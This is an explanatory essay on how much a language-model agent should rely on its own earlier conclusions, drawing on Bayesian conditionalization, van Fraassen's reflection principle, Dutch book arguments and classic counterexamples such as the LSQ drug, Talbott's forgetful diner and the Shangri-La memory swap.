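# How Much Should an AI System Defer to Its Own Earlier Judgments?

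## What does it mean for an AI system to defer to its own earlier judgment?

An AI system defers to an earlier judgment when it keeps accepting a conclusion because it reached that conclusion before. Philosophers have long asked when people should do this. Someone might have decided last year, after careful reading, that a medicine was safe, but have since forgotten most of what she read. She then has to decide whether to give last year's conclusion any weight. AI systems face this problem many times within one task. A system fixing a program may conclude in the first few minutes that the bug is in one file, and may then base hours of work on that conclusion.

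The AI systems discussed here are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which use tools like a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. An earlier judgment is any conclusion the system has already reached, whether in its reasoning, in a reply or in stored notes. This report uses the word "judgment" without assuming that the system has a mind.

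### How a model's output becomes its input

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a separate computation generates each token. An operator could pause the machine after any token, for a minute or a year, without changing the rest of the output. The text joins these computations into one piece of work, because each computation uses the conversation so far as input.

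That text, everything a language model reads before it writes its next words, is called the context. In Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, the context includes the user's messages, the developer's instructions, documents, tool results and the model's own replies, including the one it is writing. Each finished reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. The newest Claude models can take in up to a million tokens.

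In practice, the model starts from the transcript at every turn. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface other software uses to reach Claude is stateless by default, so that software sends the full conversation history with each request. At the twentieth turn, the model has no memory of the third apart from the transcript, where a sentence such as "The fault is in the caching code" is labeled as the model's own.

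In the classical AI designs that *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes, an agent keeps its beliefs in a persistent store and consults the store whenever it acts. Each belief is an entry that stays in force until some rule removes it. When a language model reaches a conclusion mid-conversation, it leaves only a sentence in the conversation, and whether that sentence continues to function as a belief depends on what the model does when it reads it again.

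### Four kinds of earlier judgment

Earlier judgments come to a model from four places, and they differ in how much of their original support comes with them.

Of the earlier judgments a system might rely on, a step in a chain of reasoning comes with the most information about its grounds. Current models usually write out long reasoning before they reply, and later steps use earlier ones as premises. If step twelve relies on step four, the grounds for step four are a few lines up in the same text.

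When a model revisits a reply from earlier in a conversation, the context includes its conclusion but may not include the reasoning behind it. Anthropic keeps previous reasoning in the context by default for its recent models, but for older ones the interface removes it before the next turn. The user has also seen the reply and may have acted on it, so changing it has a downside that changing a conclusion within private reasoning does not.

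Notes and summaries often preserve even less. Anthropic's *parametric memory and context* describes how an application can compact a conversation that is nearing the context limit. The application holds back the user's next message and asks Claude to summarize the whole conversation. The summary replaces the history, and Claude then answers the held message from the summary alone. Forty pages of evidence for a conclusion may be reduced to one line stating the conclusion. Agents that write notes to a file for a later session can lose evidence in the same way.

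It is unclear whether answers from another run of the same model, or from an older version of it, count as "its own." Shanahan lists several things that a model's "I" could refer to: the underlying model, the set of all copies now running, the copy serving one user, or a single conversation. If a user complains that the model claimed a few minutes ago to feel happiness just like a human, but the claim came from a different conversation, the model might reasonably deny having made it. Asking the model what it counts as itself does not settle much, since training can change the answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models to identify with different things. Models that learned to identify with anything that had the same parameters and reach (roughly, the same tools) recognised an identical deployment as themselves in 85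 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

How much it matters whether an earlier judgment counts as the system's own depends on the reason for deferring to it. Anyone who thinks a past opinion has authority because it is one's own needs to say where the self stops. That isn't necessary if a past opinion is treated like a reading from an instrument, because then one needs to know only how reliable the instrument was and what it measured.

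### Keep, weigh or ignore

Suppose an agent resumes a debugging task in a new session. In its notes from the previous session, it concluded that the fault was in the cache, which stores recent results for reuse. The agent can accept that conclusion without rechecking it and start rewriting the cache. It can treat the note as one piece of evidence and weigh it with whatever else it finds. Or it can ignore the note and investigate from the beginning, which produces a fresh answer, meaning one reached without consulting the earlier answer.

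An agent can keep a conclusion without being certain of it. It may be only fairly confident that the cache is at fault and still leave the question closed, because the remaining doubt doesn't justify the work of a second investigation. If it ignores the earlier conclusion, it repeats work and loses any evidence that the earlier session saw and the present one cannot see.

Counting a conclusion as evidence requires a way to describe degrees of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual one, in which a person who is 80 percent confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. For a language model, the nearest counterpart is the probability it assigns to an answer, or the number it gives when a user asks how sure it is.

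Suppose that before opening the notes, the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the fault is in the cache. It also thinks that if the fault is in the cache, it had a 0.9 chance of discovering this in its previous session and writing it down. If the fault is elsewhere, it thinks it had a 0.3 chance of recording the cache as the source anyway. Multiplying these probabilities out gives a credence for each of four possibilities: the fault is or isn't in the cache, and the agent did or didn't record the cache as the source. The agent then opens the file and finds that it did.

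| Possibility | Before reading the notes | After reading them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault in the cache, notes blame the cache | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Fault in the cache, notes blame something else | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fault elsewhere, notes blame the cache | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Fault elsewhere, notes blame something else | 0.35 | 0 |

The right-hand column follows from a procedure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. It sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1. Here the remaining probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15, which sum to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The scaling leaves the cache three times as likely as the remaining alternative, as it was before.

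The same result comes from a formula. The conditional probability of A given E, written p(A|E), is the probability of A and E together divided by the probability of E:

p(A|E) = p(A & E) / p(E) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Conditionalization is the rule that an agent that learns E and nothing more should set its new credence in A to its old p(A|E). In the example, the agent's credence that the cache is at fault rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An agent that kept the earlier conclusion would treat the matter as settled, and one that ignored the note would stay at 0.5 until its own investigation turned something up. The size of the rise depends on how reliable the agent thinks the earlier session was. If it had thought the session was equally likely to blame the cache whether or not the cache was at fault, the note would have changed nothing.

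### Trust towards the past and towards the future

The agent in that example defers to its earlier self in two ways. It treats the old verdict as evidence, and it follows the rule of conditionalization. The entry *Conditionalization* in the Blackwell Companion to Epistemology gives the motive for this rule as the thought that "our learning should reflect our past suppositions". Before the agent opened the file, its credence that the cache was at fault, supposing the notes would identify the cache as the cause, was already 0.75. The rule requires the agent to adopt that credence once it learns that the supposition is true. If it reads the notes and decides they are worthless, without any other new information, it breaks the rule. So the standard account of learning from evidence requires an agent to trust its earlier view of what the evidence would show, though not its earlier conclusion.

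People can also trust their future selves. Under the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, people should defer to their future opinions, so someone who knows she will have a credence of 0.9 in an election result tomorrow should have that credence today.

A person usually has reason to side with their later judgment over their earlier one, because the later self normally has all the evidence the earlier self had and more. This reason can fail when the later self has forgotten some of that evidence, as routinely happens with language models. After an application compacts a conversation, the model that reads the summary knows less about the matter than the model that wrote it. The earlier judgment is then better informed, although the later model may see a particular error more clearly.

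### What is unusual about the AI case

People cannot set aside their memory of an answer and consider the question as if for the first time. With a language model, an experimenter can delete the earlier answer from the transcript and ask the question again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) call this procedure "impossible in human participants" in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

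Models and their conversations are also easy to copy. Shanahan notes that users can return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue it differently, and that they can edit, copy or merge transcripts and have a different model continue the result. Many later conversations may therefore continue from one earlier judgment. A message attributed to a model may also not have come from that model. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", because developers can write them.

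Because a question is easy to repeat, a system can draw several fresh answers to it and take the most common. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this technique, which is confusingly named self-consistency sampling. If five separate runs on an arithmetic problem end in 42, 42, 17, 42 and 36, the method returns 42. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that different sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same correct answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. On two sets of mathematical questions, the 2022 paper reported gains of 12 to 18 percentage points over a single chain of reasoning for the larger models of the time. Accuracy kept rising as the number of samples grew, for example up to 40. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, suggests about 20 samples for a mathematical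 problem.

Within-context consistency is agreement between what a model says now and what it said earlier in the same context. It differs from self-consistency, which is agreement between separate runs. Separate runs have no access to one another's answers, so copying cannot explain their agreement, but it may explain agreement within one context. A model could be perfectly consistent within a long conversation, giving the same wrong answer at every turn, when ten fresh runs would have given ten different answers. Separate runs can also agree on a wrong answer, because they share the same training and a misconception from that training can become the majority answer.

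### Why the question has grown

Until recently most exchanges with language models were short, so a stale conclusion had little time to do damage. The usual measure of how this has changed is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities. A model's 50-percent time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its measurements in August 2025. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving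 fast and becoming harder to measure.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the machine runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since many workers could split them up. The typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that "only make sense if you know what you already tried". Later steps in such tasks depend on earlier conclusions, so an agent that ignored all of its earlier judgments could not finish them.

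Keeping every earlier conclusion is also risky. If a task rests on fifty conclusions and each has an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all fifty are right is about 36 percent. An agent could instead recheck every earlier conclusion before drawing each new one, but that would take 1,225 rechecks for fifty conclusions.

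## What is the reflection principle, and what supports it?

In his 1984 article *Belief and the Will*, van Fraassen stated the reflection principle as a rule about how a person's present credences should fit with the credences she may have later. In symbols:

P0(A | P1(A) = r) = r

P0 stands for her credences now and P1 for her credences at some later time. A is any proposition, and r is a number from 0 to 1. The formula means that her present credence in A, supposing that her later credence in A will be r, should be r. If she supposes that she will be 70 percent confident of rain tomorrow morning, she should be 70 percent confident of rain now, under that supposition. The principle applies only when she gives some probability above zero to her later credence being r, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero.

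The principle requires her to be 70 percent confident now only on the supposition that she later will be, and she may think that unlikely. She must treat her future self as people treat an expert they fully trust. Someone who relies completely on a weather forecaster is 70 percent confident of rain on the supposition that the forecast will be 70 percent, whatever they think before hearing it. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes a person who satisfies the principle as treating her future self as an expert on every proposition. Spohn (2023) notes that this is plausible because the later self usually has more evidence.

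### Present credence as expected later credence

A person who satisfies the principle and knows exactly what her later credence will be must have that credence already. Usually she doesn't know, and then the principle ties her present credence to an average. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, give an abstract example whose numbers fit a traveler worried about a delayed flight. She has a credence of 0.5 that it will snow overnight. If she learns in the morning that it snowed, her credence in a delay will be 0.6, and if she learns that it didn't, her credence will be 0.2. Probability theory requires her present credence in a delay to be

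P0(delay) = 0.5 × P0(delay | later credence is 0.6) + 0.5 × P0(delay | later credence is 0.2)

The reflection principle sets the two conditional credences on the right at 0.6 and 0.2, so her present credence must be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is her expected later credence in the technical sense of a probability-weighted average, even though she is certain that her credence in the morning will be either 0.6 or 0.2.

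The averaging rule is weaker than the original reflection principle. Suppose the traveler thinks she overreacts to news about the weather, so she gives a delay a probability of only 0.5 if her later credence is 0.6, and 0.3 if it is 0.2. The two errors cancel, so her present credence and her expected later credence are both still 0.4, as the averaging rule requires. But she violates the reflection principle in both cases, because she does not fully trust either later credence.

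### The betting argument

Van Fraassen's 1984 argument uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person regards as fair but that loses her money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 that a coin will land heads and 0.75 that it will land tails. She regards 75 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and for one that pays a dollar on tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.50 and collects $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such cases to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. David Lewis extended the method to bets placed at different times, and argued that a person who does not update by conditionalization is also open to a sure loss. A series of bets of this kind is called a Dutch strategy, and van Fraassen constructed one against anyone who violates the reflection principle. He later acknowledged that the statistician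 Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument in 1983.

In one example of the strategy, an agent has a credence of 0.25 in rain, conditional on her later credence in rain being 0.5. This violates the reflection principle, which requires 0.5. She also thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her later credence will be 0.5. Briggs's general recipe for the bets, applied to a ticket that pays $40 if it rains, works as follows.

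1. Now, the agent sells the bookmaker the ticket for $10, on the understanding that the sale is off unless her later credence turns out to be 0.5. Supposing that it does, she expects to pay out 0.25 × $40 = $10, so the price is fair.
2. Also now, she takes a side bet that wins her $8 if her later credence is 0.5 and costs her $2 if it is anything else. A 0.2 chance of $8 is worth $1.60, and so is a 0.8 chance of $2, which makes this bet fair too.
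3. Later, and only if her credence in rain is then 0.5, the bookmaker offers to sell her a $40 rain ticket for $20. By her credence at that time, the ticket is worth exactly $20.

| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later credence 0.5, rain | −$30 | +$8 | +$20 | −$2 |
| Later credence 0.5, no rain | +$10 | +$8 | −$20 | −$2 |
| Later credence not 0.5, rain or no rain | $0 | −$2 | not offered | −$2 |

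With bets 1 and 3, if the agent's later credence is 0.5, she sells a ticket for $10 and buys an identical one for $20, so she loses $10 whatever the weather. If her later credence is anything else, she neither gains nor loses money on these two bets. She wins $8 on the side bet in the first case and loses $2 on it in the second, so her total loss is $2 in all three rows.

Her loss depends on how far she departs from the principle and how likely she thinks the later credence is. If n is her credence in A given a later credence of r, and d is the chance she assigns to that later credence, she loses d × (r − n) for each dollar the ticket pays. In this example, she loses 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per dollar, or $2 on a $40 ticket. If n is larger than r, the bookmaker takes the other side of every bet. The bookmaker can write down the whole plan in advance without any information about the weather.

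### What the sure loss is meant to show

Few people will meet such a bookmaker, and anyone who did could refuse to bet. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected to arguments of this kind on the ground that an agent would foresee the later bets and decline the early ones. That objection has force if the argument is a warning about losing money, but its defenders mean it to show a flaw in the agent's initial opinions. Before any evidence arrives, she values the rain ticket at $10 on the supposition that her later credence will be 0.5, yet she knows that on the same supposition she will later value it at $20. The bets only express that mismatch in dollars. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, calls a violation of the reflection principle a symptom, "within the current epistemic state, of a deeper defect".

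He illustrates the point there with a boy who trades toys. The boy values one block at three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He is therefore content to trade three marbles for one block today, and he knows he will be content to buy them back in a year for nine blocks. He ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. If the boy refused the second trade because he saw where it led, he would not be indifferent to it when the time came, as he is in the story.

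Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, points out that to guarantee the loss, the bookmaker must offer the third bet exactly when the agent's later credence is 0.5, and so must learn that credence without error. Suppose the credence is 0.5 but the bookmaker misjudges it and doesn't offer the third bet, and the day stays dry. The agent then wins $10 on the first bet and $8 on the second, for a total of $18. According to Rescorla, once such mistakes are possible, someone who obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditionalization faces no sure loss for violating reflection, though someone who follows another updating rule still does.

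A defender can answer that the agent surely knows her own credences, so it is fair to let the bookmaker know them too. Rescorla denies that she knows them. A defense attorney may be nearly certain that a client is guilty and yet be convinced of having serious doubts. Zollman and Dorst examine what follows if people can be wrong or unsure about their own credences. In their example, an agent will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her present credence in heads is 0.5 and her expected later credence is 0.75, so she violates the principle. If she remembered how she reacts to each result and knew her own credence, she could work out from her uncertainty that the coin had landed tails. She must therefore either stop being certain of something she was once certain of or fail to know her own credence.

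In the first case, a bookmaker can exploit her in all three of the betting arrangements that Zollman and Dorst consider. In the second case, if she is known to act reliably on her credences, her behavior reveals the credence she could not introspect, and in two of the three arrangements she either corrects herself or loses money. If her actions don't reliably reflect her credences, the violation can last and may even be rational. So the betting argument is strong against people who can clearly introspect their own credences, but much weaker against everyone else.

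Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, also questions what should count as a Dutch book. She proposes that bets expose incoherence only if they would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved, just as an inconsistent set of sentences cannot all be true under any interpretation. The argument for the laws of probability passes this test, but the argument for reflection fails it. If "her later credence is 0.5" is reinterpreted as a claim about something else, the third bet no longer comes at the right time. Rescorla agrees that the argument for reflection fails but rejects Mahtani's reasoning, because people bet on a particular claim, not on a string of words that might have meant something different.

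### The puzzle of self-doubt, and van Fraassen's answer

The agent in the rain example might have an ordinary reason for her credence of 0.25. Perhaps she has noticed that she is gloomy in the mornings, and that when she thinks rain is as likely as not, it rains one day in four. That sounds like modesty, and she could coherently think the same of a friend. If the first two bets concerned the friend's credence, the bookmaker would have to place the third bet with the friend. The agent would then win $18 in one outcome and lose in the others, so her loss would not be certain. Van Fraassen's argument thus seems to imply that people are incoherent if they admit about themselves what they could coherently admit about anyone else.

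The philosopher David Christensen held that a person's credences on two different days need to agree no more than two people's credences do, and concluded that bets spread over time reveal nothing irrational. Briggs replies that inference and planning would be impossible if a person's earlier and later beliefs fitted together no better than those of strangers. Briggs accepts the betting argument for conditionalization but interprets the one for reflection differently. Somebody who believes that two of her own beliefs contradict each other may well be right, and holding that belief is not itself a contradiction. Briggs calls this state self-doubt. Similarly, a person who violates the reflection principle suspects that she will fail to conditionalize, and if the suspicion is well founded, she is not wrong to have it.

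Van Fraassen accepts that the principle binds people, and explains it with a view of belief called voluntarism. On this view, stating a credence is more like making a commitment than reporting a fact about one's mind. Van Fraassen imagines asking someone to marry him. She replies that she fully intends to, and that statistics show such intentions lead to marriage in 78 percent of cases. Her answer could be true and sincere, but something is still wrong with it, because she was asked to commit herself and instead forecast her own behavior as if it were somebody else's. According to van Fraassen, a person who says "if I come to think rain is an even chance, it will probably stay dry" does the same with her opinions.

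Van Fraassen connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "it will rain tomorrow, and I do not believe that it will rain tomorrow" could easily be true of the speaker, but nobody can coherently assert it, because the second half takes back what the first half expresses. On this notion of incoherence, which does not depend on losing bets, an opinion can be incoherent because of what a person does in expressing it, even when the facts it describes are possible. This also explains why the problem arises only in the first person. He suggests that the apparent arrogance of trusting oneself as the principle demands "may be a logical illusion".

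In his 1995 paper, van Fraassen treats the commitment as one of integrity. If someone asks the keeper of a department's cookie fund whether she will steal from it, she says no rather than estimating the odds from her record. Likewise, van Fraassen argues, a scientist who learns that her diet over the next five years will incline her towards materialism should reply that, now that she has been warned, she will change her mind only for good reasons. A person can make this commitment and still expect to be careless or mistaken, as long as she cannot foresee that her errors will lead her away from the truth in a particular direction. If she expects to lose control of her thinking altogether, van Fraassen holds that the principle does not apply to what she says at that time, because it will not express her opinions.

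Whether this settles the puzzle depends on what a credence about one's own future opinion is for. When a suitor or a colleague asks, a pledge is the appropriate answer and a statistic is evasive. But the woman who means to marry may also have to decide whether to pay extra for a refundable booking, and for that she needs a probability. Her sincerity and the 78 percent figure are both evidence for estimating it. A person planning around her own later judgment also needs a probability, because resolving to think well does not guarantee that she will. Critics make this point with cases such as a drug known to distort judgment, where deferring to the later opinion looks foolish.

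### The 1995 version without bets

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the principle on betting, because he thought this brought in a theory of decision that might be oversimplified. He argued instead from the example of a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain on the evening news and updates it overnight for the morning news, following his own manual. One evening he announces 50 percent. Someone studies the manual and finds that whatever data arrive overnight, the morning figure will be below 20 percent. The forecasting procedure is plainly defective, and we can see this without considering any bets. The forecaster has violated the General Reflection Principle, which requires a person's current opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions that, as far as she can now tell, she may come to have about it at a given later time.

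Van Fraassen supports this by counting how often a forecaster is right. Suppose the forecaster announces "rain" when his probability is above two thirds, "no rain" when it is below one third, and "some chance of rain" otherwise. He does well if his definite announcements are usually right, and if it rains on between one third and two thirds of the days when he is indefinite. Take 100 days on which his procedure leads him to announce "rain" in the evening and only "some chance of rain" the next morning. If it rains on more than two thirds of those days, his morning announcements were too weak. If it rains on fewer, more than a third of his evening announcements were false. His record will be poor either way, and he could have known this in advance.

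The example shows that the evening forecast is inconsistent with the manual's updating procedure, but not which of them is wrong. If the manual is sound, the forecaster should have announced a lower figure in the evening. But following the manual might instead mean discarding good evidence overnight. Van Fraassen advises the forecaster to revise his procedures, which is different from telling him to adopt the morning's opinion early.

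The general principle covers people whose opinions are too vague for a single number, such as someone who thinks rain is two to three times as likely as not. For precise credences, it looks weaker than the principle of 1984. The traveler with possible later credences of 0.2 and 0.6 in a delay could have any credence between them, not just 0.4. Van Fraassen recovers the stronger principle by applying the range requirement to expected values as well as to probabilities. Let q be the profit from paying x for a ticket that is worth 1 if A is true, where the purchase goes ahead only if the person's later credence in A is exactly x:

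- q = 1 − x if her later credence is x and A is true
- q = −x if her later credence is x and A is false
- q = 0 if her later credence is anything else

At the later time she will regard q as worth nothing on average. If her credence is then x, the expected profit is x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0, and if it isn't, no purchase takes place. The range of values she may come to put on q therefore contains only zero, so its expected value for her must be zero now. Writing X for "her later credence in A is x", this means

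(1 − x) P0(A & X) − x P0(not-A & X) = 0

Rearranging gives P0(A & X) = x P0(X), and dividing by P0(X) gives P0(A | X) = x, which is the reflection principle. One step assumes, as van Fraassen openly states, that at the later time she knows what her credence then is. Rescorla rejects much the same assumption in the betting argument, so the original principle still depends on self-knowledge even when the argument for it doesn't involve bets.

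### Why conditionalization leads to reflection

Another argument for the principle relies on neither bets nor commitments. An agent that is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence satisfies the principle automatically. For example, the debugging agent is about to open its old notes and has a credence of 0.5 that the fault is in the cache. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the notes blaming the cache, which would raise that credence to 0.75, and 0.4 to their blaming something else, which would lower it to 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. Supposing that its later credence will be 0.75 therefore amounts to supposing that the notes blame the cache, and its present credence on that supposition is already 0.75, as the principle requires. Its expected later credence also equals its present credence, since 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

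The general proof has the same shape. List everything the agent might learn as E1, E2 and so on, so that exactly one item is true and the agent will learn which. If it is certain to conditionalize, its later credence in A will be P0(A | Ei) for whichever Ei is true. Its later credence will therefore be r exactly when the true item is one of those for which P0(A | Ei) = r. Adding up over just those items,

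P0(A and later credence is r) = sum of P0(A | Ei) P0(Ei) = r × sum of P0(Ei) = r × P0(later credence is r)

Dividing both sides by the probability that the later credence is r gives the reflection principle.

Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case in which the balance is less obvious. An analyst starts out thinking a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally probable. After five heads in a row, her credence in the unknown bias has risen to 16/19, or about 0.84. She thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that the next toss will also be heads, which would raise her credence to about 0.90. She should not raise it in advance, even though it will probably rise, because tails would lower it to about 0.60, and this larger but less likely fall exactly offsets the likely small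 rise. Statisticians call a sequence of credences with this balance a martingale, and researchers have since used the property to test language models.

Results also run in the other direction, from the reflection principle to Bayesian updating. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves that a shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones can be modeled as conditionalization if and only if the earlier and later credences satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. Metodiev and colleagues prove that once Bayes' rule fixes an agent's credences after every event it might learn of, only one way of responding to individual observations satisfies the principle, apart from differences with probability zero. They point out that the theorem assumes Bayes' rule, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts the rule.

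Van Fraassen found it remarkable that nobody had raised the criticisms of reflection earlier, since conditionalization, which implies reflection, was already so prominent. He did not think that rationality requires people to conditionalize, and he offered reflection as a weaker requirement that might replace conditionalization. But the implication is narrower than he suggested. As Briggs reports, Jonathan Weisberg showed that van Fraassen's version of the proof confuses the opinions an agent might actually reach with the opinions it thinks it might reach. An agent that will conditionalize perfectly may still not be certain that it will. The proof works only if the agent is certain that it will conditionalize and that what it takes itself to have learned will be true.

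## When is it wrong to trust one's later judgment?

Hardly anyone can be certain of always conditionalizing on true evidence, because people forget things, drink too much and believe persuasive friends. Since van Fraassen's 1984 article, philosophers have used such possibilities to construct counterexamples to the principle, in which deferring to one's later opinion seems like a mistake. Briggs sorts these cases into six types, roughly following Luc Bovens's 1995 classification.

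### Six cases

In a case David Christensen described in 1991, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone learns that she will take it tonight, so she is certain that her credence in being able to fly will soon be 0.99. The reflection principle implies that it should already be 0.99. But the drug produces this confidence in everyone, whether or not they can fly, so knowing that she will have it gives her no evidence about whether she can fly.

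In a case that William Talbott published in the same year, a woman is eating spaghetti and meatballs and knows that she will eventually forget this meal. She will then remember only that she has spaghetti at 10 percent of her dinners, so her credence that she had it at this one will be 0.10. Her later self will be reasoning correctly from less evidence, but it would be absurd for her to adopt that credence now, with the plate in front of her.

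Frank Arntzenius's 2003 case looks similar, except that the person loses no memory. Monks are taking a traveler to Shangri-La, and they toss a fair coin to choose the route. If it lands heads, they go through the mountains. If it lands tails, they go by sea, and on arrival the monks replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. The coin has landed heads, and she can see the mountains around her. She will arrive with an accurate memory of them, but she will know that she would have the same memory if she had come by sea. Her memory will therefore be useless as evidence of her route, even though nobody has tampered with it, and her credence in having taken the mountain path will drop from 1 to 0.5.

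In a 1992 example from Patrick Maher, a friend of a magician named Persi is 90 percent confident that Persi knows how a fair coin landed. She knows that he is eloquent enough to convince her completely, so if he tells her it landed heads, she will become certain of heads. The reflection principle requires her to be certain of heads now, on the supposition that she will be certain later. But there is a 10 percent chance that Persi is guessing, and half of his guesses are wrong, so her credence on that supposition should be 0.95. Unlike the drugged person's later confidence, hers is good evidence, though somewhat too high.

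In Briggs's version of Bovens's example, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. Most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. She suspects her credence in the hypothesis will fall to 0.01. According to the principle, the more probable she thinks this fall is, the lower her credence should be today. The objection is that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it, so she should stand by her hypothesis until she has that evidence.

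Briggs adds a case about changing standards. An agnostic is deciding whether to enroll at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, and she expects that studying there would turn her into a theist. Supposing that her later credence in God's existence will be 0.9, the principle requires her to have a credence of 0.9 now. Yet her enrollment doesn't seem to be evidence that God exists. (Briggs gives 0.9 as the chance of her conversion and then uses the same figure for her later credence. The argument needs only the later credence.)

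### From certainty to suspicion

Mahtani points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012) that several of these cases need a small change before they count against the principle. Talbott's diner is certain that she will forget. On one reading of the principle, because she knows her later credence will be 0.10, she ought to be only 10 percent confident now that she is eating spaghetti. That reading is wrong, since she can see the spaghetti on her plate. On a more plausible reading, she should not both know that her later credence will be 0.10 and have a different credence now, but the principle leaves open which of the two she should give up. On this reading, Briggs cannot use the original case against the principle, because Briggs also has to fault the diner for being certain that she will fail to conditionalize.

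Mahtani therefore changes the story so that the diner only suspects she will forget, and puts the chance at, say, one in five. Supposing that her later credence will be 0.10, she is still almost certain that she is eating spaghetti, so she violates the principle on either reading. Yet she doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, since her memory may well fail. The drug case can be fixed the same way, by having her only fear that someone will slip LSQ into her drink.

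Van Fraassen defends the principle without amending it. He sets LSQ aside because what a person says under its influence is not her own opinion. Richard Jeffrey had proposed restricting the principle to changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable, but van Fraassen thinks most people can correct for milder influences. For example, when people whose chilblains hurt before rain find the condition getting worse, they start to predict rain only after more pain than before.

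The defense is hardest to maintain in cases between these extremes, such as one that van Fraassen himself describes. After an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine, a rum tart and a brandy, a man says confidently that he can drive home. It is unclear whether he is expressing an opinion or showing a symptom of drunkenness. Van Fraassen answers that if the man is only a borderline case of a rational person, he cannot be a clear case of a rational person violating the principle. That may be true, but it doesn't help the man decide before dinner how much to rely on what he will think afterward.

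For cases of forgetting, van Fraassen suggests that the later self should have no definite opinion about any particular day. A year after eating a croissant for breakfast, he would have a view only about how many croissants he ate per month at that time. A completely vague opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, which includes his present certainty, so he satisfies the general version of the principle. But this vagueness throws away information. If the diner remembers a rate of 10 percent and knows nothing special about the evening in question, her evidence supports a credence of 0.10, and she would need that figure to evaluate a bet. The traveler to Shangri-La has even less reason to be vague, because a fair coin chose her route.

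### Two selves or one

If the people in these cases are reasonable, critics of the principle have to explain why the betting argument against them fails. Christensen does so by comparing one person at two times with two people. Suppose one woman is 25 percent confident of rain and sells a $40 rain ticket for $10, while her neighbor, who is 50 percent confident, buys one for $20. A bookmaker who trades with both of them makes $10 whatever the weather, but neither woman has made a mistake. Christensen thinks the same holds for one woman who makes the first trade on Monday and the second on Tuesday. Someone who believes a claim and later believes its denial has changed her mind, which is not inconsistent in the way that believing both at once is.

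This explanation discards too much. David Lewis's argument for conditionalizing also relies on bets spread over time, so Christensen has to reject it too. Briggs's point that planning needs some coherence over time also counts against his explanation. A doctor might order a blood test because a positive result would make an infection likely, then get a positive result and, having learned nothing else, consider an infection unlikely. It wouldn't be surprising for two doctors to disagree in this way, but if a single doctor could be expected to do it, there was no point in ordering the test. The coherence Briggs has in mind lets people change their beliefs and only rules out policies for changing them that make no sense given what they believe now.

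In 1994, Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock kept the principle but limited the people it describes. They imagined "Rational Joe," who avoids obvious blunders and usually gives his evidence the right weight. Joe knows he is fallible, but he expects to overrate his evidence as much as he underrates it. Suppose he thinks that if he ends up 60 percent confident of something, his evidence is equally likely to support 50 percent or 70 percent confidence. Then his present credence, supposing his later one will be 60 percent, is 0.5 × 50 percent + 0.5 × 70 percent = 60 percent. He satisfies the principle without believing his later judgment will be right.

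Most people know that their errors lean in one direction, and they would do badly to imitate Joe. Briggs compares people who do so to people who copy the angels by never apologizing. Briggs also finds the proposal incomplete. The people in the six cases need only think a mishap has some chance of happening, even if it never does, and it is odd to count that as falling short of an ideal. Green and Hitchcock also don't explain where the betting argument fails, or whether the argument for conditionalization fails with it.

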